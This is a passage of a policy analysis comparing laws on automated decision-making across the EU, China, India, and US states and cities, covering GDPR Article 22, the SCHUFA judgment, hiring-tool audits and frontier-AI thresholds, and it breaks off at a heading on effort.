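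Ben Green (2022) was more pessimistic after examining 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty tools look more legitimate. The Allegheny result suggests that reviewers' ability to catch a bad score depends on having independent information to compare it with. Article 22's wording doesn't distinguish reviewers who have such information from those who see only the score, although the Working Party's guidance does to some extent.

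### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ. OQ then used the right of access to ask SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and also asked it to erase the data (*CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*). SCHUFA gave only general information. The regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

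SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this argument and held that the score itself is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU's conclusion rests on this finding.

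The judges also worried that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, OQ would be left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, as Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains.

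The judgment therefore moves the test for human involvement back to when the agency's software produces the score. No human weighs the score at that point, so a loan officer who signs the refusal afterwards doesn't take the score outside Article 22. The court also read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes.

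In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score to meet the test. A bank that refuses 99% of low scorers meets it, but it's unclear whether one that refuses 70% does. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* records that the court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had proposed asking whether the lender relied on scores "in accordance with consistent practice". The ruling omits those words, so it's also unclear whether a court should look at the lender's general practice or at the individual loan. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law on credit scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice. Because the ruling concerns scores passed to a third party, a bank that builds its own scoring model can argue that it isn't affected.

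Courts have since extended the reasoning beyond banks. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers made the final choice about each person's support, but the court held that the estimate could itself be the automated decision if the advisers drew strongly on it. The court sent the case back for findings on whether they did.

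The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. An agency that relies on trade secrecy must disclose the secret to the authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court used the ruling to order a credit agency to supply a proper explanation within four weeks. A customer couldn't count on the same explanation if a bank employee had genuinely weighed the score along with other evidence.

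### The proposed rewrite

The European Commission proposed a package of digital reforms in November 2025. The AI part became law in July 2026 as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The data protection part, which would rewrite Article 22, is still a proposal.

At present, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision unless one of the three grounds applies. Under the Commission's version, such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the same three grounds applies. A decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank could then rely on the contract ground even if its staff were able to assess loans themselves.

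Neither change would alter the threshold terms "solely" and "similarly significantly", so a decision that is outside Article 22 now would still be outside it. The rewrite would widen one exemption, which would weaken protection for people the definition already covers.

The Commission says the package isn't meant to weaken protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, disagreed and wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would "weaken Article 22". Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. That example is only partly relevant because the decisions may not have been solely automated, in which case neither version of Article 22 would have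 covered them. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials had reviewed the files the software flagged, without being told why it had flagged them.

The change from a right to a permission probably matters less than the new wording on necessity. Both versions allow the same three kinds of decision, and under the SCHUFA judgment, the article is already a prohibition. However, courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permitted cases less strictly.

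The Council's drafts restore the wording about a right. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, says that this keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. But a recital in the drafts keeps the Commission's looser view of necessity. The June draft adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, which compares automated methods only with each other, not with a person reading the file. EDRi had welcomed the first Council draft in March, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), for leaving the structure of Article 22 unchanged.

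The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data, on which the GDPR depends. Under its proposal, information wouldn't be personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person behind it. A scoring company that received files with codes instead of names could have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it, which would have reopened the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed. The Council rejected this change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

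Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February, and negotiations between the two will follow, according to Rudl's (2026) *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the negotiations finish, the 2016 wording applies.

Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has gone further. Since 5 February 2026, its version has allowed significant automated decisions on any ordinary legal ground, with safeguards, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. The same reform wrote the Working Party's idea into the statute, so a decision counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it.

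### The AI Act's list of uses

The AI Act regulates the same decisions according to their subject. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The recruitment entry covers software that filters applications, evaluates candidates or places targeted job adverts, so it includes the advertising system that Article 22 would probably miss. But a use that isn't listed is outside these rules, however much it matters to people. For example, software that a letting agent uses to rank applicants for a private flat isn't high-risk, although several American states include housing in their laws on such decisions.

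A listed system can still escape the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard layout.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human's assessment without proper review.
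- It only prepares for an assessment.

The Act's rule that such a system "shall not be considered to be high-risk" is worded like part of a definition but works in practice as an exemption, because the provider must still document its assessment and register the system. An authority that disagrees with the assessment can examine the system and reclassify it.

A further rule keeps most ranking software in the high-risk category. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means evaluating them automatically from their personal data. Software that scores job applicants does this, so its provider can't avoid the category by arguing that recruiters are free to ignore the scores.

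Careful human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas the AI Act makes human oversight one of the duties for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can stay alert to the risk of trusting the systems too much. People affected by a decision based on a listed system can also ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if a human took the decision.

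The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus package so that it could extend that deadline quickly, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) explained in March. The rules for listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

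### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since November 2021. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to automatically analyse or assess people's habits, interests, finances, health, credit status and similar matters, and to make decisions. The definition doesn't contain the word "solely". It could be read as requiring the program itself to decide, but it probably also covers some decisions in which a human takes part, because Article 24 gives people an extra right against decisions made *only* by automated means. The word "only" would be unnecessary if the definition already excluded all decisions involving a human.

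Article 24 therefore has several layers:

| What the company does | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Makes any automated decision | Transparent decision-making, and fair and impartial results |
| Sets prices or other terms of trade | No unreasonable differences in how it treats individuals |
| Sends personalised marketing or information | An option that isn't based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse |
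| Makes an automated decision with a major effect on someone | An explanation on request, and the right to refuse a decision made only by automated means |

The law also requires an impact assessment before a company starts automated decision-making, and the company must keep the record for at least three years.

The rule on prices responds to a practice that Chinese consumers call "killing the regulars" with big data. A travel app might charge a loyal customer who never compares prices more than a newcomer for the same hotel room. Each overcharge is small, and Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not cover it, because paying an extra 40 yuan is much less serious than being refused a loan. China's rule doesn't require a minimum effect, but it bans only "unreasonable" differences in price, and a company can argue that a discount for new customers is ordinary business. The rule also covers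 only trade, so it doesn't help a worker whose app offers him a lower rate than his colleague, although the general duty of fairness might.

In 2024 the Chinese government added a consumer rule that doesn't mention automation. It bars businesses from charging different prices for the same goods on equal terms without the customer's knowledge. The rule also applies to a shopkeeper who sets prices by hand, and nobody has to prove what the software did.

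The Chinese law covers more decisions than the GDPR but restricts them less. A European company needs one of three grounds before it makes a solely automated decision with significant effects. A Chinese company can normally go ahead, and the person affected has to object, which people won't do if they don't know that software rejected them.

### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 also defines "automated", as any digital process that can operate automatically, on instructions or otherwise, to process data. The Act uses the term to define "processing", which means wholly or partly automated operations on digital personal data. This covers nearly anything a computer does with someone's details, from sorting a spreadsheet to refusing a mortgage. The Act does not use the definition to grant any right against automated decisions.

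The nearest provision requires an organisation to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them to make a decision that affects the person. This applies whether a human or a program decides. People can also ask the organisation to correct their data, but they can't demand a human decision or an explanation of the result. The Act therefore helps an applicant who was refused a loan because of a debt she had already repaid, but not one who was refused because the lender's model gives people from her district lower scores.

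An expert committee chaired by the former judge B. N. Srikrishna, whose 2018 report began the drafting of India's law, considered a right like the European one but wasn't convinced by it. The committee objected that human reviewers can be prejudiced too, and preferred to make organisations build fair processes in advance. Wilson's experiment gives some support to that objection. The 2023 Act omits the right and includes little of the alternative. Only "significant data fiduciaries", which the government selects for the scale and sensitivity of their data, must carry out impact assessments and check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights under the Act. Under rules issued in November 2025, the main duties begin in May 2027.

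### 500 applicants, 20 on the screen

Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a job. Software scores them, and the recruiter sees only the top 20, interviews five and hires one. The software has rejected 480 people without anyone reading their applications.

| Law | The 480 whom nobody saw | The 20 whom the recruiter saw |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Covered; the company needs one of the three grounds | Outside, if the recruiter really chooses |
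| EU: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply | High-risk duties apply |
| China | Fairness and transparency; explanation; right to refuse a purely automated decision | Fairness and transparency; perhaps an explanation |
| India, from May 2027 | Accurate data only | Accurate data only |

In the EU, the 480 rejections fit the recitals' example of recruitment without human intervention well. The company might argue that the recruiter decided by choosing to look at 20, but she chose only a number and considered nothing about the other 480 applicants. The company would then need a legal ground for rejecting them automatically. Consent is doubtful, since an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. The Working Party accepted that automatic shortlisting might be necessary for a contract when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. Necessity is harder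 to argue for 500, because at a minute each a recruiter could read the other 480 in eight hours. Under the Commission's rewrite, the fact that a person could do the work would no longer defeat the company's claim of necessity.

A cheaper option for the company is to show the recruiter all 500 names in order of score and let her reject 480 of them with one click. Under the Working Party's test, that is still a token review. If she opens each of the 480 files for ten seconds, which takes 80 minutes, the answer is less certain, and the applicants would have to find out what she did before they could dispute it. They can ask the company for their data, but the Commission also wants to let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes "other than the protection of their data". An employer might make that objection to a request from someone gathering evidence for a discrimination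 claim. The Council's June draft would instead require proof of an abusive intention.

If an outside firm runs the software, the SCHUFA judgment may bring that firm under Article 22 as well. This is clearest if the firm keeps its own profiles of candidates and sells scores to many employers, as SCHUFA does with borrowers. A supplier that processes applications for one employer, on the employer's instructions, is less likely to count as having made a decision, and the employer remains responsible.

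If the recruiter did take part, Chinese applicants would have more legal protection, because the duty of fairness would still cover the ranking. It's less clear that the definition covers a score based on degrees and work experience, because its list of matters doesn't include them, though the list is open-ended. The 480 could demand an explanation and refuse a purely automated decision, but the company may have filled the job by then.

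An Indian applicant could make the company correct a wrong graduation date. If the date was right but the software ranked graduates of other universities above her, the data protection act would give her no grounds for complaint.

The recruiter may notice at the interview if the software has overrated someone, but in all of these places she can't correct the most likely error, which is underrating someone. That person's application is among the 480, and the company will probably never learn that it missed a good candidate. The AI Act comes closest to dealing with this, because its duties on testing and data quality apply to the ranking before any recruiter sees it.

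## Automated decisions in American state and city law

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so states and cities have written their own. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to hiring and promotion. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations and Colorado's SB 26-189 will apply to a wider range of decisions, including those on loans, housing and health care. SB 26-189 replaces a 2024 Colorado act, SB 24-205, which never took effect.

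### How much the software must contribute

Each law has its own phrase for the part that software must play in a decision. The table lists these phrases from narrowest to widest.

| Law | Wording | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| California's regulations | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making | The employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions |
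| Colorado's SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 (repealed) | "substantial factor" | The output assists the decision and could change the outcome |

In California, a human counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A manager who signs whatever the software recommends fails this test, much as she would under Article 22 of the GDPR. If she meets all three conditions, the duties on automated decisions don't apply, even if she agrees with the software every time.

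New York City's definition can cover a decision that a human made, depending on how the employer weights its criteria. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score, their experience and their education. If the software score counts for 34% and the others for 33% each, the law applies. If the employer moves one percentage point from the software score to experience, the law no longer applies, although hardly any hiring decisions would change. The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) don't explain how to weigh a recruiter's general impression, which has no percentage.

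Colorado's new definition doesn't mention the human's role, as the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) points out. Human review is a remedy that people can request after a bad decision. The 2024 act was even wider, because the software's output only had to be capable of changing the result. Its definition also expressly included any AI-generated content about a person that a company used as a basis for its decision.

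### Silence in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can't use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city doesn't require tools to reach 0.8. The employer only has to publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

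For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, about five months after enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Any number of the other 373 employers, from none to all, could have broken the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such software, and some may never have heard of the law. Others may have notified candidates by email, commissioned an audit but kept the result private, or decided that their tool didn't meet the definition.

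Much of this uncertainty comes from the definition, which depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, and outsiders can't observe that. Two employers can use identical software while only one of them has to commission an audit. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the definition doesn't have to record its reasons, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the decision. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody can tell whether an employer's silence is lawful.

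Missing results also make the published ones harder to interpret. About 96% of the impact ratios the researchers collected were above 0.8. The tools may be fairly even-handed, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Publishing a bad ratio could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, and such lawsuits can cost employers far more than the fines for failing to publish. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

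A larger search gave similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits that companies had published by November 2024. They included audits from only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98% of them use software to track job applications. That comparison probably overstates how many audits are missing, because tracking software doesn't always score applicants. The paper also found that many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data, and that tools which seemed to meet the 0.8 standard could often fail it once those applicants were counted.

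The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

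All 32 companies the department checked had published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had therefore checked only employers that already accepted that the law applied to them. For everyone else it relied on complaints, but applicants who receive no notice don't know there is anything to complain about. In September 2024 the department said it had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

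The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but the law produces hardly any evidence about employers that publish nothing. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, so employers that don't publish an audit still face little risk of an inspection.

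### Why Colorado replaced its first act

SB 24-205 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how AI treats or affects protected groups. Companies that used high-risk systems had to run a risk management programme, assess each system every year and tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

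Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies feared the act would drive businesses out of the state. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the act until June 2026. A working group then drafted a replacement, according to Mondaq. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the 2024 act. Attorney General Phil Weiser promised not to enforce the 2024 act that summer while the new legislation was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

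The new act drops the risk management programmes, the annual assessments and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) consists mostly of notices and individual rights. A company must tell people that it uses a covered tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and describe the software's role. That person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that automatically rejected 480 applicants could argue that reviewing all of them is not commercially reasonable.

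California reached a different compromise. The first formal draft of its regulations, in November 2024, also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. Governor Newsom urged the state's privacy agency not to stifle the AI industry, and the agency narrowed the definition to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*). But people the regulations cover can generally opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

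Colorado instead kept a wide definition and reduced companies' duties. More people will therefore probably learn that software affected a decision about them, but the law does not require companies to check whether their software is biased.

### The rulemaking and the lawsuit

SB 26-189 lets the attorney general clarify what "materially influence" means. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards, which differ mainly in how minor a factor must be before it stops counting.

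Under the wider standard, Ogletree Deakins explain, a factor would be too small to count only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so it could count even if other factors mattered more. Under the narrower standard, an output could be too small to count if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". The department chose the narrower standard in its interim draft of 6 October, but kept a presumption from the wider one.

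The draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the software's output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information or consistently applied a fixed cut-off, such as a rule that every nurse must have a licence.

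This presumption could solve part of New York's problem. A company needs evidence from the time of the decision to rebut it, so even an employer that thinks it is outside the definition has a reason to record how its recruiters used the score. But the presumption helps only once the attorney general has begun to investigate, and a company that wrongly gives no notice is unlikely to attract complaints.

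At the department's hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The department appears not to have adopted final rules as of early December. The statute requires rules on explanations and human review by 1 January, but leaves rules on material influence optional.

The effect of xAI's lawsuit is harder to determine. Mills (2026) reported in October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that enforcement was suspended because of the suit, although the new act wasn't yet in force and the suit had challenged its predecessor. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date. A court could yet delay it, but companies would be unwise to rely on that.

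### The other conditions

Software can materially influence a decision and still fall outside SB 26-189, because the law covers only technology that processes personal data and produces an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Software that sets rents for a whole neighbourhood from market prices does neither, even if some families can't afford to live there as a result.

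The decision must also concern one of the areas of life that the act lists. American laws differ considerably on these.

| Area | New York City | California | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissal and pay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education, housing, lending, health care | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance, essential government services | No | No | Yes | Yes |
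| Legal services | No | No | Yes | No |

The definitions of these areas exclude some people too. Colorado's 2026 act covers work only if it creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. An app that suspends a driver whom it lawfully treats as an independent contractor would be outside the act, although the Dutch authority fined Uber for similar suspensions. California's regulations cover independent contractors, but they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's act has no minimum size and covers non-profit organisations.

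New York City's law covers only people who have applied for a specific job or are being considered for promotion. If a recruiter's software searches online profiles and invites promising people to apply, the law doesn't cover the people who aren't invited, most of whom will never know the job existed.

Colorado's rights to an explanation, a correction and a human review also apply only after an "adverse outcome". A refusal counts, but a price counts only if it is materially worse and reasonably likely to limit the person's access. A borrower whose interest rate is slightly higher because of a software score may have seen the general notice, but she probably can't demand an explanation.

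The act also removes several activities from the definition of a consequential decision:

- Advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation. Targeted job adverts are therefore outside the act, although the EU's AI Act lists them as high-risk.
- Technologies for preventing fraud. Software that wrongly flags benefit claimants as fraudsters could be outside the act, even though government benefits are on the list.
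- Low-stakes processes such as routine scheduling, and narrow data-processing tasks that don't materially influence a decision.
- Presenting information for human review, if the system doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

The new act also leaves out effects on groups. If a lender's software rates women slightly lower than equally reliable men, each refused woman can ask for an explanation of her own case, but that explanation won't show the pattern. SB 24-205 would have required the lender to look for it. The new act keeps discrimination law in place and confirms that both the software's developer and the company using it can be liable, so the women can still sue if they discover the pattern some other way.

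New York's audits show group results but don't explain individual rejections. They cover only sex and race, not age or disability. A tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment could therefore disadvantage people who have been ill without affecting the published ratios.

### A résumé-screening tool

Suppose a company large enough for California's regulations to apply uses software that scores every résumé out of 100. Its recruiter understands the score and is free to ignore it. The results depend on how the company uses the score.

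| Use of the score | New York City | California | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below 60 and nobody checks | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The recruiter reads every résumé; the score counts for half and two other criteria for a quarter each | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| The recruiter reads every résumé; the score and two other criteria count equally | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Arguable |

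In the last row, the score could still decide a close contest, so the 2024 act would have covered it. Under the 2026 act, the draft presumption applies if the result matches the score. The company could argue that the other criteria counted for two thirds of the decision, but nobody has yet settled whether that is a "significantly larger role".

Even where all four laws apply, they give a rejected applicant different protections. In New York she could have received advance notice and could read a table of impact ratios. In Colorado she could get an explanation and perhaps a human review. In California she could normally opt out or appeal, but the regulations exempt tools used solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if they work and don't unlawfully discriminate. A company that relies on this exemption must still tell her about the tool, but a company that avoids the definition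 by adding a competent reviewer does not have to.

### A chatbot that summarises patient files

Suppose a hospital's doctors use a chatbot to condense long patient files into a single page. A doctor reads the page and decides against an operation, without knowing that the chatbot left out a test result that would have changed her mind.

New York's law doesn't apply because the decision has nothing to do with employment. California's regulations cover automated decisions to provide or deny health care, but the doctor made this one. The patient could argue that the doctor didn't analyse the other relevant information, since she read only the summary. However, California's privacy statute largely exempts medical records that health privacy laws already protect, so the patient would probably still lose.

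Colorado's 2024 act might have covered the chatbot, because the doctor used the AI-generated summary as a basis for her decision. The act exempted some AI recommendations in health care, but not those considered high-risk, so the hospital couldn't have been sure that the exemption applied.

The 2026 act clearly excludes the chatbot. Its definition of automated decision-making technology leaves out tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. If the chatbot also recommended against the operation, it would be doing more than summarising, but the hospital would still be exempt from most of the act because it is subject to federal health privacy law. The hospital would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

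The exclusion for summaries assumes that a summary leaves the decision to the human, but a chatbot that shortens a file has to omit details, which the reader then can't weigh. The same problem could arise in hiring, where the health exemption doesn't apply. If a chatbot reduces each of 500 résumés to three lines and the recruiter reads nothing else, the details it includes could determine who gets an interview. Colorado's exclusion would probably still apply. New York's law probably wouldn't cover the chatbot either, because a neutral summary is not a prediction or a classification. If the chatbot added "strong candidate" to some of the summaries, both definitions could cover it.

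### The argument over narrow wording

Business groups want laws to cover software only when it actually makes the decision. In California, the state's chamber of commerce argued that the privacy statute let the agency regulate only decisions made without human involvement (CalChamber, 2025). In Colorado, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked for a narrower test, closer to California's, and warned that different state thresholds would complicate compliance. The résumé table supports that complaint, because a company using the same software in the same way in all three places can have duties in one and none in another.

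Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce made the most detailed case against Colorado's presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Crenshaw welcomed the narrower standard but argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. For example, a recruiter and a program might assess 100 applicants separately and agree on 85. The presumption could cover all 85 decisions if the recruiter looked at the scores afterwards, even though the scores changed none of them. Crenshaw thinks this removes the incentive to pay for careful human review and penalises accurate software.

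He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but an investigator who saw only the results couldn't tell a recruiter who copied the program from one who independently agreed with it. Experiments on biased CV-screening software suggest that copying is a real risk. According to 林 (2026), in *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護*, the wider standard that the department proposed in August would have let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. That is a fairly easy way for a careful employer to answer the charge, and the final rules could list it explicitly.

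Civil rights groups want broader coverage. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said that it and two other advocacy groups urged Colorado in October to strengthen its rules. Their best evidence comes from New York City. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, told Columbia News Service that many employers were using the human-involvement condition as a loophole. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the city's definition. In its account of the rulemaking, the city says it changed the definition "to ensure greater focus".

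New York's experience shows what happens when only the employer knows whether the definition applies. It doesn't prove that a wider definition would have reduced discrimination, since nobody knows how many employers use covered tools. Crenshaw would replace the presumption with a test of whether the reviewer had authority, expertise and independent information. The test is sensible, but the attorney general would have to establish those facts inside each company. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the act's first financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

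## What a drafter can measure

A law on dangerous AI models has to use some observable feature to decide which models or companies it covers. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describes four kinds of threshold. Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance* summarises them as developer size, training cost, model performance and impact, such as the number of users. In practice, drafters have used or proposed six measures.

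| Measure | What someone has to know | Who knows it, and when | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations, counted by the law's rules | The developer, before training starts | Distil a larger model, or spend the compute on longer answers |
| Tested capability | How well the model does difficult or dangerous tasks | Whoever tests it, once the model exists | Test lightly, or not at all |
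| Research spending | Yearly spending on AI research | The developer, from its budget | Split the spending between companies |
| Revenue | Sales in the previous calendar year | The developer, each January | Live on investors' money |
| Number of users | How many people or businesses use the product | The developer, some time after release | Let people download the model, or use it without registering |
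| Use | What someone uses the system for | The company using it, from the day it starts | Describe the purpose as something else |

### California's criteria

Under SB 53's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, state officials reviewing the statute's definitions, including its thresholds, should aim for ones that are simple to apply. Developers should be able to apply them early, ideally before they begin to train or deploy a model, and someone other than the developer should be able to check the result.

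The same section is meant to keep "frontier model" referring to models at the frontier of AI development. A definition that is accurate in California's sense can still miss a small model with a dangerous speciality. A legislator worried about biological weapons needs a threshold that covers the models that could help someone make one, whether or not they are at the frontier.

### Training compute

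Compute does very well on early determination, since developers can estimate it before training, but it is less simple than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a compute threshold leaves open:

- Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy. Does the developer count the repeated part twice?
- Does an experimental technique count if it didn't improve the model?
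- If a model goes on learning after its release, does all of its everyday use become training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law also cover the next model, which uses that design and needs much less compute?

Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and the same model would then be a frontier model in only one state. A developer near the threshold would tend to choose the answer that suits it. To challenge that answer, a regulator would have to audit the training records, which outsiders normally can't see, so compute is also hard to verify from outside the company.

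Training compute is becoming a less accurate measure of a model's capability. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the earlier example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047's compute threshold would almost certainly not have covered it. A compute threshold also considers each small model separately, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working together is safer than one large model.

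The California academics still thought compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). That view is reasonable if the other measures are worse.

### Tested capability

Lawmakers worried about what a model can do would most obviously test its capabilities. The EU's AI Act formally works this way, since its 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and an annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

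This makes the EU's definition more accurate in principle, because the standard rises with the best models. But the Act doesn't specify which tests to use or what score is high enough. The Commission could run the tests that Burden and colleagues proposed for measuring generality on both a new model and the leading ones, and compare the results. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each area of ability, and that choice could change a model's rank, since a model that excels at mathematics may be mediocre at general knowledge.

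Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. A legal threshold doesn't require such a scale, because it only separates models above a line from those below it. It does require that models be ranked in the right order, and that order changes with the choice of tests.

#### Effort

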